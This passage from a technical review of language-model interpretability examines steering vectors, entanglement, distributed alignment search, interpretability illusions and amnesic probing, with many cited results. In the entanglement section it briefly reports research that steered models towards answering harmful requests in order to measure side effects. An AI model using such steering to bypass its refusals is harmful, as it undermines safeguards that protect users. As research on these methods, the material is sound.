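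Vectors can also fail to carry over between domains. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes a method for finding the direction of a concept's parent, such as "part of Japan" for Tokyo. The method learns a linear map from the activations for children to those for their parents. On Llama 3.1 8B, a map learned in one domain, such as organisms, could often still identify parents in another, such as locations. Edits based on a map from another domain were much less successful, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. The model may organise its hierarchies similarly across domains, but the directions that change its answers seem to be mostly specific to each domain.

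### Controls on the edit

Steering results can be compared across formats or models only if the edits themselves are comparable. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set out controls for this and applied them to 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their concepts came in pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, or Einstein and Shakespeare. They built each vector from sentences that mention or describe the concept, minus a neutral average, and measured its effect on neutral prompts.

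The strength of the edit is relative to the length of the activation:

h → h + c ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

In every model, setting c = 0.2 makes the added vector a fifth as long as the activation it changes. If the researchers had added v itself, the relative size of the change would have depended on the lengths of v and h.

A vector for Paris then has to pass three tests on the quantity

S = log P(words about Paris) − log P(words about Tokyo)

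The Paris vector must raise S, the Tokyo vector must lower it, and random directions must do neither. The random directions check for general disruption, but this test is fairly easy to pass, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little influence on any particular answer. In the study of hierarchical concepts, for example, edits succeeded 56 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, and random edits of the same size succeeded 0.14 percent. Requiring the Tokyo vector to lower S is a harder test. If the Paris and Tokyo vectors only made the model more likely to mention any city, each would raise both terms of S and leave S about the same.

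Wu and colleagues also chose the layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They compared the results with those from the same procedure on shuffled labels or pseudo-concepts, and calculated confidence intervals.

To see how much these controls matter, the researchers first ran a simpler test on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They added the unscaled vector at a fixed layer and strength and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size, but the test couldn't show whether larger models had concepts that were easier to steer, because the size of the intervention relative to the activation also differed between models. The unscaled vector's length varied between 12 and 27 percent of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size.

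Scaling the strength alone did not make the results consistent. The table shows the share of concepts that passed all the tests, first with the edit at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and c = 1, then with the layer and strength chosen using other concepts.

| Model | Fixed layer and strength | Selected on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
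| Qwen3 4B | 25% | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 79% |
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 75% |

The best layer in every model was about 80 percent of the way through, although someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that steering breaks down in larger models, the opposite of what the unscaled vectors suggested. The middle column also comes from only eight concepts, compared with 24 in the last column, so chance probably explains some of its fluctuation.

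With the controls in place, the vectors had a clear effect in every model, but there was no significant trend with model size. S rose by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling of the number of parameters (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). The data therefore no longer support the apparent rise, but a moderate rise remains possible. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a trend this large would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also found that correcting any one of the three choices (the units, the readout, or the fixed layer and strength) was enough to remove the original trend.

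Stronger steering can also make the output worse. In one example, the task for Llama 3.1 8B was to write a short everyday story. At a steering strength of c = 0.2, the Paris vector moved a woman's morning coffee to a window overlooking a Parisian street. At c = 0.35, the model wrote "Parisian" over and over. A readout that only counts words about Paris would give the useless text a higher score.

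A more careful score can prevent this. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate steered responses from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and used fluent language. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the rest. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than every steering method they tested. This matters for choosing how to control a model, but it is little evidence against the concepts, because a vector may correspond to something the model represents even if a prompt activates it more effectively.

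The controls on the Paris vector cannot show what kind of thing it represents, because a vector that merely promoted the target words ("Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French") could pass every test. Wu, Zhao and Chen suggest building the vectors from sentences that leave out the concept's name and measuring effects that don't depend on particular words. For Paris, that might mean asking which currency is used there or which river runs through the city.

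### Side effects and entanglement

Many answers can change together because an edit changes too much. Researchers call this problem entanglement, where steering one behaviour also shifts others it was supposed to leave alone. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured entanglement for five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models towards answering harmful requests, or away from social bias or hallucination, and tested behaviours they had not targeted.

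They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (score with steering − score without it) / (1 − score without it)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. Entanglement measures how much the scores on the other behaviours change. Projecting out the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts was the most effective method in both models, and also the most entangled.

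Earlier research on steering models to answer harmful requests had mostly looked for side effects on factual questions and reasoning. Siu and colleagues found relatively small changes there, but larger ones in sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and in how often the models described themselves in human terms.

If a vector that makes a model answer harmful requests also makes it more sycophantic, both behaviours may depend on a shared concept, such as a tendency to go along with whatever the user wants, or the vector may combine separate codes. The researchers suspect that many side effects come from shared mechanisms for interpreting prompts, not just from overlap between concepts. In that case, the behaviours would share a mechanism rather than the concept the vector was meant to represent.

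As with the bundle of country codes, splitting the edit can help to distinguish these explanations, provided there is an independently obtained vector for sycophancy. Let v be the original vector and s the one for sycophancy, both of length 1, with a cosine similarity of ρ. Then

v = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) w

where w also has length 1 and is perpendicular to s. Adding v at strength α adds αρ of the sycophancy vector as a by-product. If ρ is 0.3, w still makes up about 95 percent of v's length. The researcher can now steer with the w part alone. If the model still answers harmful requests but is no longer more sycophantic, the original vector was probably mixing two codes. If both effects largely disappear, even though most of the vector remains, the small part along s was probably driving both. If neither changes much, s may not be a good vector for sycophancy, or the two behaviours may depend on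 something else in w.

Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering reduced entanglement, often with little loss of effectiveness. This method applies the vector only when the activations suggest that a prompt is of the intended kind. It is useful in practice, but it mostly works by avoiding prompts where the vector would have side effects, and doesn't make the vector itself more specific. To learn what a vector represents, researchers also need to test it without the condition.

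### Deciding beforehand which answers should move

The study of hierarchical concepts reports side effects as well as successes. Each edit subtracts the direction for one parent concept and adds the direction for another, for example to make the model say that Tokyo is part of France. To measure side effects, the researchers applied the same edit to something with a third parent, such as a city in China, and counted how often the model stopped giving the correct answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared their method with directions from a linear classifier and from simple averages.

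| Method | Intended change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learned map from child to parent | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The learned map changed far more of the intended answers than the classifier did, with only slightly more side effects. The averages had the fewest side effects, but mainly because they had little effect overall. Their ratio of intended changes to side effects was about the same as the learned map's.

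A side effect of 0.21 could occur even if the model had a perfectly separate code for each country. This edit adds a fixed amount of "part of France" whether or not the city was in Japan to begin with, so a strong enough edit could move a Chinese city to France. A concept swap of the kind Anthropic used would change much less here, because it exchanges only the amounts already present. It would help to know what the wrong answers were. If most of them were "France", the edit was working on inputs it wasn't meant for. If they were scattered across other countries, entanglement between the country codes or general disruption would be more likely.

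The same researchers also ran a test in which a geographic hierarchy determines in advance which answers should change. They edited only the country of a city, then asked separately about its country, region and continent. If Tokyo moves from Japan to China, the country should change while the region (Eastern Asia) and the continent stay the same. If it moves to France, all three should change. This is a form of discriminant validity, with the added advantage that the answer to a single question, such as the one about the continent, should change after some edits but not others. An edit that changes every answer, or none, will therefore fail some of these predictions.

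For locations on Llama 3.1 8B, the learned map produced these success rates:

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% (should change) | 85% (should stay) | 85% (should stay) |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% (should change) | 55% (should change) | 85% (should stay) |
| On another continent | 30% (should change) | 56% (should change) | 63% (should change) |

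It is easier to predict that an answer will stay the same than that it will change, because an edit that has no effect will usually leave the answer as it was. Of the three methods, simple averaging produced the directions that were best at preserving answers and worst at changing them. Across all five domains, about 65 percent of the learned map's intended changes failed on this model, and in most of those cases the original answer still ranked first.

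Even so, the averages follow the hierarchy. The continent changed in 63 percent of the cases where it should have, and stayed correct in 85 percent of the cases where it should not have changed. A vector that simply disturbed answers about geography would probably not do both.

The last row is harder to reconcile with a single country code that the model uses for every answer. The edit targets the country, yet the continent changed about twice as often as the country did. Since the researchers used the same cities for each question, the continent must have changed without the country in at least 33 percent of cases. The vector for France may also include something that promotes Europe. Or the link between Tokyo and Japan may be so strong that the model preserves it by another route, even while it works out the continent from the edited code. The researchers do not claim that the edit rewrites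 the whole hierarchy for any one city. Counting how often all three answers change for the same city would test this better than comparing the averages.

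## Concept subspaces learned on one task and tested on another

The steering vectors and lens vectors in the earlier sections came from averages or derivatives, and researchers checked afterwards whether they changed the right answers. A more direct method is to adjust a subspace until an edit there produces the intended answers on a training task. Success on that task shows little, because the subspace was fitted to achieve it. A much better test is to try the subspace on a task it was not fitted to.

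### Matching a causal model to activations

Causal abstraction is a framework for judging whether a network carries out some simpler algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each one depends on others. For a language model that decides on university applications, it might be:

name → race

race, grades, activities, letters → admit or reject

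To test whether the network has anything corresponding to the middle variable, "race", the researcher picks a candidate part of the activations and then makes the same change in the causal model and the network. In the causal model, the researcher gives one applicant the race of another and works out the new decision. In the network, an interchange intervention replaces the candidate part of the first applicant's activations with the same part from a run on the second applicant. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of applicant pairs for which the network's decision matches the causal model's.

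A single neuron rarely corresponds to a single variable, so the mapping usually begins by re-expressing the activation h in new coordinates, φ(h). Some of these coordinates stand for race. The edit replaces them and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. With a rotation, the race coordinates span a subspace R, and the edit is

h′ = P⊥ h(target) + P h(source)

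where P projects onto R and P⊥ onto everything perpendicular to it. The target is the applicant whose decision should change, and the source is the applicant whose race goes in. If R were just the first of three coordinates, a target of (2, 5, 1) and a source of (7, 0, 4) would give (7, 5, 1).

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds R by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights as they are:

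R = the subspace S that minimises Σᵢ −log q_S(oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the causal model's decision for pair i, and q_S(oᵢ) is the probability that the network gives that decision after an edit to S. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The objective depends only on the subspace's effect on the output, so a subspace that produces the right decisions scores well whether or not it is how the network represents race.

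### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used this method on two small models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They generated profiles of applicants to 20 universities and 40 kinds of job. Each applicant's name suggested that they were White, Black, Latino or Asian. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to each profile. Gemma admitted 62 percent of the applicants with White names and 50 percent of those with Black names. Adding an instruction not to discriminate made this bias worse.

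For each pair, the researchers set the correct answer oᵢ to Gemma's decision when given the target's qualifications with the source's name. This meant they didn't have to write out a full causal model specifying how Gemma weighs grades against letters. However, a name can convey gender as well as race. A subspace for "names that Gemma favours" would fit these answers just as well as a subspace for race.

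IIA was highest at the last token of the prompt, reaching 85 percent at layer 10 for admissions and 84 percent at layer 12 for hiring. The researchers balanced the answers so that guessing would score about 50 percent. Editing the subspace also scored higher than copying the whole activation, which transfers the source's qualifications too. But the model answers right after the last token, so the activation there may already contain a partly formed decision. Asking the edited model which race the name suggests would help show whether the subspace represents race or only the name's influence on the decision.

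Nguyen and Tan then used the subspace to reduce bias. They measured bias with BiasScore, which is the standard deviation of the model's decisions across the four races for a fixed set of qualifications, averaged over many profiles. It runs from 0, when race makes no difference, to 50, when the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. Replacing each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races lowered the score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions. In hiring, the same replacement in the hiring subspace lowered it from 8.55 to 5.31.

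To test transfer, they applied the subspace learned on admissions to three new settings. Each cell in the table gives the BiasScore and the percentage-point change in the overall acceptance rate.

| New setting | No edit | Race component averaged | Random subspace removed | Whole layer averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Admissions, profile in bullet points | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
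| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

Hiring is the only success of the three, and the random control makes it less convincing. Removing a random subspace lowered the score by 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 for averaging the race component. Both subspaces had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains about a quarter of the squared length of any given direction, so it would overlap with a race direction too. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random components were deleted while race components were averaged. Averaging within a random subspace would be a better control.

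With bullet points, the score fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. Its acceptance rate dropped from 41 percent to under 4 percent, and a model that rejects every applicant has a BiasScore of zero. Nguyen and Tan attribute the failure to the format, but the free-text prompt also included an instruction to be very selective and gave an acceptance rate of 1 percent, while the bulleted prompt gave 20 percent.

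When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole layer reduced the bias about as much as averaging the race component, so the improvement is not evidence that the learned subspace holds the relevant information. This prompt also left out the name, so Gemma had to get the race from an explicit word that had not appeared during the search for the subspace.

### Less bias but little control

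The same transfers look less successful when measured by IIA. When prompts used bullet points or stated race outright, the admissions subspace scored no better than a random one. On the hiring task, it scored worse than the subspace learned on hiring.

The disagreement is clearest in the transfer from hiring to admissions. A subspace learned on hiring had near-random IIA on admissions, yet averaging its component lowered the admissions BiasScore from 11.91 to 8.32 and barely changed the acceptance rate. Neither control did as well. Someone who measured only bias might conclude that the two tasks share a representation of race, the opposite of what IIA alone might suggest.

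Nguyen and Tan explain this by arguing that disturbing part of the race representation is enough to reduce bias, whereas an interchange has to write in another applicant's race accurately and keep the activation within the range the model normally produces.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose admissions decisions depend on a direction u, along which one group of applicants has the value +1 and another −1. The direction v that we learned on hiring has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Averaging along v multiplies the difference between the groups by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, so it removes over a third of the signal. If we instead take an applicant at +1 and swap in the v component of an applicant at −1, the value along u becomes

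1 − 2 × 0.6² = 0.28

when it should be −1. If the decision depends on whether this value is positive, the swap never changes it. A partial overlap between two codes can therefore reduce bias substantially without giving any control over individual decisions.

IIA is the more relevant measure for the shared-variable hypothesis because it tests whether the model can use the first task's encoding of a value when performing the second task. But poor IIA could also result from how DAS fits a subspace. A 500-dimensional subspace may include many dimensions that don't affect hiring decisions, because nothing in the search excludes them. Swapping those dimensions could interfere with admissions decisions even if the two tasks do encode race the same way.

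Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. A subspace learned with bullet points reduced bias in free-text admissions from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptances, and its IIA was higher than the baselines. The reverse transfer was the one that made Gemma reject nearly everyone. If both prompts used a single code in the same way, transfer should have worked in both directions, unless the search on free text also picked up something specific to that prompt.

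LLaMA's best IIA was only about 72 percent, and none of its transfers meaningfully reduced bias. In one transfer, the BiasScore fell from 27.70 to zero, but only because the model accepted everyone.

### A grammatical relation that carries over

Work with DAS has found better transfer in grammar. In "I know who the man liked", no object follows "liked" because its object, "who", comes at the start of the clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after the verb the gap. The same relation appears in different-looking constructions such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

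Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models handle seven such constructions with a common mechanism. They used Pythia, a series of open models, and searched for a single direction a of length 1. The edit is the one-dimensional case of the earlier formula:

h′ = h(target) + (a·h(source) − a·h(target)) a

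For example, the target might be "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him", and the source might be "I know who the man liked", which can end there. A successful edit makes the model treat the target as if it could end there too, so a full stop becomes more likely and "him" less likely.

They trained the direction on all but one of the constructions and tested it on the one left out. They also applied it to two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, where the choice is between "is" and "are". The other compared verbs that need an object with verbs that don't, such as "liked" and "ran", so it had the same possible continuations as the main task but no filler. In sentences with one clause, the direction had a significantly larger effect on the left-out constructions than on either control, at every position they edited.

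Without the second control, a direction that merely promoted full stops could explain the result. The control is informative mainly at the verb. Before the verb, its paired sentences differ only in unimportant ways, such as "Last night" and "Yesterday", so an interchange would transfer little whatever the direction represents.

Transfer was strong at the verb in other respects as well. The researchers fitted a regression to their effect scores, which measure how far the edit shifts the log odds towards the source's continuation. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, its coefficients imply these average scores at the verb:

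| | Same kind of filler as in training | Other kind of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Construction included in training | 11.6 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out | 10.8 | 6.8 |

"Kind" here means whether the filler refers to a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Leaving a construction out of training made little difference, but changing "who" to "what" lowered the score by about 4 points, even though standard accounts of these constructions treat the two alike. The direction therefore seems to represent something narrower than "there is a gap to fill". At the filler itself, leaving a construction out had a larger effect, lowering the score from about 4.0 to 2.0.

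This design also tests whether an edit combines several separate codes. A vector built from averages can easily combine them, as with the bundle of country codes, but training DAS does not favor including a code for a construction that is absent from the training data. If each of the seven constructions had its own perpendicular code, a direction trained on six of them should have little effect on the seventh. A single direction is also much less likely than a 500-dimensional subspace to include other codes by accident.

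The sharing was uneven. Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time and found that directions from common constructions tended to work on other constructions, while rare constructions tended to respond to directions from others. They suggest that a model sees too few examples of the rare constructions to develop separate mechanisms for them. Relative clauses were an exception, since they were the most common construction but their directions transferred little to others. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these constructions, similarly describes a shared representation to which constructions contribute unequally.

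Transfer was also weak between sentences with one clause and sentences with two. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction trained on single clauses worked on the first few words, where nothing yet distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. It became much less effective at "said" and recovered only towards the final verb.

These two studies differ too much in method to show that grammar has shared codes and race doesn't. Boguraev and colleagues measured a shift in odds, which can be large without changing the most likely word, whereas Nguyen and Tan used IIA, which counts only changed decisions. Boguraev and colleagues also trained on several constructions at once, while Nguyen and Tan trained on a single setting. Learning a small race subspace from several kinds of decision, and testing its IIA on another kind, would make the comparison fairer.

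### A patch through a dormant pathway

An edit can produce exactly the right answer without touching the variable that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y by way of three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network uses only h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

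If the target has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We can patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant directions. The activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the target's activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x. The information about the source came from the disconnected number and reached the output through the dormant number, while h₃ stayed at 1.

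The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary". An earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP block between these two groups of heads seemed to contribute little.

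DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP block that appeared to carry the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. Values above 100 percent mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the patch's intended effect.

| What the researchers patched | Inside the MLP block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
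| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction doesn't affect the block's output, yet removing it eliminated most of the patch's effect, as we would expect if the patch worked like the one in the small network. Removing the corresponding part of the residual-stream direction, which the later heads don't read, made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers, so the effect didn't depend on anything the block had learned.

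Testing on a second task would expose some of these patches. If the small network had a second output that read only h₃, the patch would leave that output at 1 while the first changed to 5. But a second output that read all three numbers with the same weights as the first would also change to 5. In GPT-2, the patch affects a signal that later heads use, so it might also change the model's output on any other task that relies on those heads. Success on such a task would be evidence for a shared variable in the residual stream, but not in the MLP block where the researcher made the edit.

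New wording is an even weaker test. Makelov and colleagues evaluated their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used in training, and the MLP direction still had its effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that a good direction can also fail the check when its disconnected part is removed. In the small network, h₃ is the right variable, but part of its direction lies in the space of changes that don't affect the output. Patching along only the rest of the direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

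That figure depends on keeping the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, gives 5. But the combination of disconnected and dormant directions also gives 5, so both pass the rescaled check. This is because the network has only one output, so removing the changes that don't affect it leaves just one direction to patch along. The MLP block in GPT-2 has many outputs, so the check can be more informative there.

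Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the residual-stream direction. They would treat such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. A measure based on preferences can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this strength could together change the answer.

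The two sides agree more about the value of further tests. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction could match a trivial causal model that always returns the source's answer. They expect these directions to fail on other facts, and say that if they did generalise, it would be evidence for a more interesting causal model. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where an earlier component can't bypass the edit, and checking how the direction works inside the model as well as its effect on the output.

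### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

So far, φ has been linear. Causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some concepts may not be encoded linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ is unrestricted, almost any network can match almost any algorithm perfectly.

The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every required output. Roughly, a sufficiently complex φ could then act as a lookup table. It could identify the input from its activation, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and convert each edited set of values into an activation that leads to the right answer. φ would then do all of the algorithm's computation, and the network would only need to keep its inputs distinct.

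Experiments show that this can happen. On the task with Mary and John, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may still be informative about the model. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

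A second task could help here, as long as the researcher keeps φ fixed. There is no reason to expect a map that memorised how to produce the right names in one task to produce the right answers in another, especially in a random network. If the researcher retrains φ on the second task, or trains it on both tasks together, the theorem applies again and a perfect score is possible even if the tasks share nothing. Transfer with a fixed map is therefore some evidence against a lookup table, but not proof, because the two tasks may be similar enough for the same table to work for both.

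### Edits outside the natural range

The dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. Combining parts of two natural activations can produce one that would never occur in an unedited run. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures with three common methods, including DAS and adding differences between averages. They argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. If the departure has no effect on any later layer, it doesn't affect a claim about the output. It is more serious if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

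One of their examples has the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

In natural activations, h₁ and h₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. A target of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and a source of (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the target produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. Because the output matches the source's, a researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the decision, although h₂ normally has no net effect.

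Other departures appear harmless until the context changes. In another example, an edit meant to change the answer from B to A leaves some activity in a normally silent unit that also contributes to a third answer, C. If a separate signal from the context has strength 0.7, the model answers A, as intended. At 0.8 it answers C, although without the edit the signal would need a strength of at least 1 to produce C.

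A second task would expose this problem if it happened to supply the stronger signal. It would not expose the problem in the h₂ example if both tasks read y. Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in several contexts. Because nobody can test every context, they also recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

They have some evidence that this distance predicts transfer. They trained small networks on artificial data with two known variables, then compared ordinary DAS with a modified version that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values. On the original task, both had an IIA above 99 percent, although ordinary DAS produced activations more than four times as far from the natural ones. When they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another, the modified version did better. Across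 these tests, the distance during training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

In a separate experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding the same kind of pull to DAS reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering IIA. Interventions that score highly on the training task can therefore depart from natural activations by quite different amounts. So far, the link between distance and transfer has been clear only in the artificial networks, where the researchers knew in advance that both groups of classes used the same two variables.

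## Removing a concept and checking what still works

Most of the edits so far put something into a model, such as another country or a steering vector. A researcher can also take a concept out and see which tasks the model can no longer do. If the model's answers about France's capital, language and continent all get worse while its answers about Japan stay the same, the answers about France apparently all depended on the removed part.

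Inferring a shared concept from a removal is riskier than inferring it from a swap, because general damage to the model can also make several answers wrong at once. Several tasks failing together is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has shown that the edit was specific to the concept.

### Amnesic probing

The standard design comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which is now mainly of historical interest. It studied BERT, an early transformer from Google that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The researchers trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then projected out the direction it used. A new probe could often find the property along another direction, so they kept training probes and projecting until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label:

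h → Pₖ … P₂P₁h, with Pᵢ = I − θᵢθᵢᵀ / ‖θᵢ‖²

Here θᵢ is the direction of the i-th probe. If the property has many values, each round removes several directions. If BERT predicts words less accurately after these removals, its predictions depended on the property.

This conclusion requires two controls. One removes the same number of random directions to measure how much damage any removal of that size would do. The other gives the model the correct labels back and retrains its final step. If performance doesn't recover, the edit removed more than the property.

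Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly in this test, where it could see the word itself.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
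| Type of named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with accuracy well above the 59 percent expected from guessing, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy didn't predict how much removal would hurt. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their edit changed the activations just before the final prediction, so it could only test what that last step uses.

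### Removing too much

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves very little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original method with ones that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between the average activation for that category and the average for all the others. Each cell shows word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions instead.

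| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 9% / 5% | 79% / 94% |
| Part of speech, fine | 15% / 5% | 65% / 94% |
| Part of speech, broad | 73% / 90% | 87% / 94% |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results can't show whether BERT uses grammar. Mean projection passes the control every time, as does LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. BERT seems to use the fine categories, but removing them precisely lowers accuracy by about 29 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

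The average also hides large differences between kinds of word. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the broad categories by mean projection, accuracy fell from 88 to 21 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 80 percent to zero on conjunctions. On verbs it stayed at 42 percent.

Removing a single direction can still damage another property whose direction overlaps with it. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions doesn't reveal this damage, because random directions are unlikely to overlap with that property. Detecting it requires a test on inputs where the concept is absent. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports such a test for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. As expected, removing these features made ungrammatical sentences more likely, and the effect was larger than from removing random features.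 But it often changed the likelihood of grammatical sentences by about the same amount. Only one grammatical phenomenon passed all three of the study's criteria.

### Separate codes for nouns and verbs

Removal can also show whether two parts of a model encode a concept in the same way. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, gave BERT sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies" and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". The correct choice depends on "boy" being singular. The researchers learned one set of number-removing projections from nouns and another from verbs, then applied each set at the noun and at the blank.

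The noun projections hurt performance at the noun and did almost nothing at the blank. The verb projections did the reverse. Weak edits can't explain the missing effects, because each set of projections hurt performance at one of the two positions. BERT seems to represent "singular" differently for nouns and verbs.

Lasri and colleagues also trained a single linear probe on nouns and verbs together, and it predicted grammatical number almost perfectly for both. That result alone would have suggested that nouns and verbs share an encoding of number, but a probe can succeed without a shared encoding. If nouns encode number along u₁ and verbs along a perpendicular direction u₂, a probe that reads along u₁ + u₂ works on both, even if the model never uses that sum.

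The effect also depended on the layer. Removing grammatical number at the noun was harmful only up to layer 8, and removing it at the blank was harmful only after layer 9. By the later layers, the information has already reached the blank, so a researcher who edited the noun at layer 10 would wrongly conclude that the noun's number is irrelevant. Most of the information travels through other words in the sentence. Stopping the blank from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to it lowered accuracy by up to 40.

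Later work suggests that the codes may be less narrow. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found a feature for plural verbs that raises the probability of the French "sont", the Italian "hanno" and the Portuguese "são", so one verb code can apparently work in several languages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models by disabling the 1 percent of units most responsive to each, and found that different kinds of agreement relied on overlapping units. This is compatible with the BERT result, because the same set of units can encode two perpendicular directions.

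### What removal leaves behind

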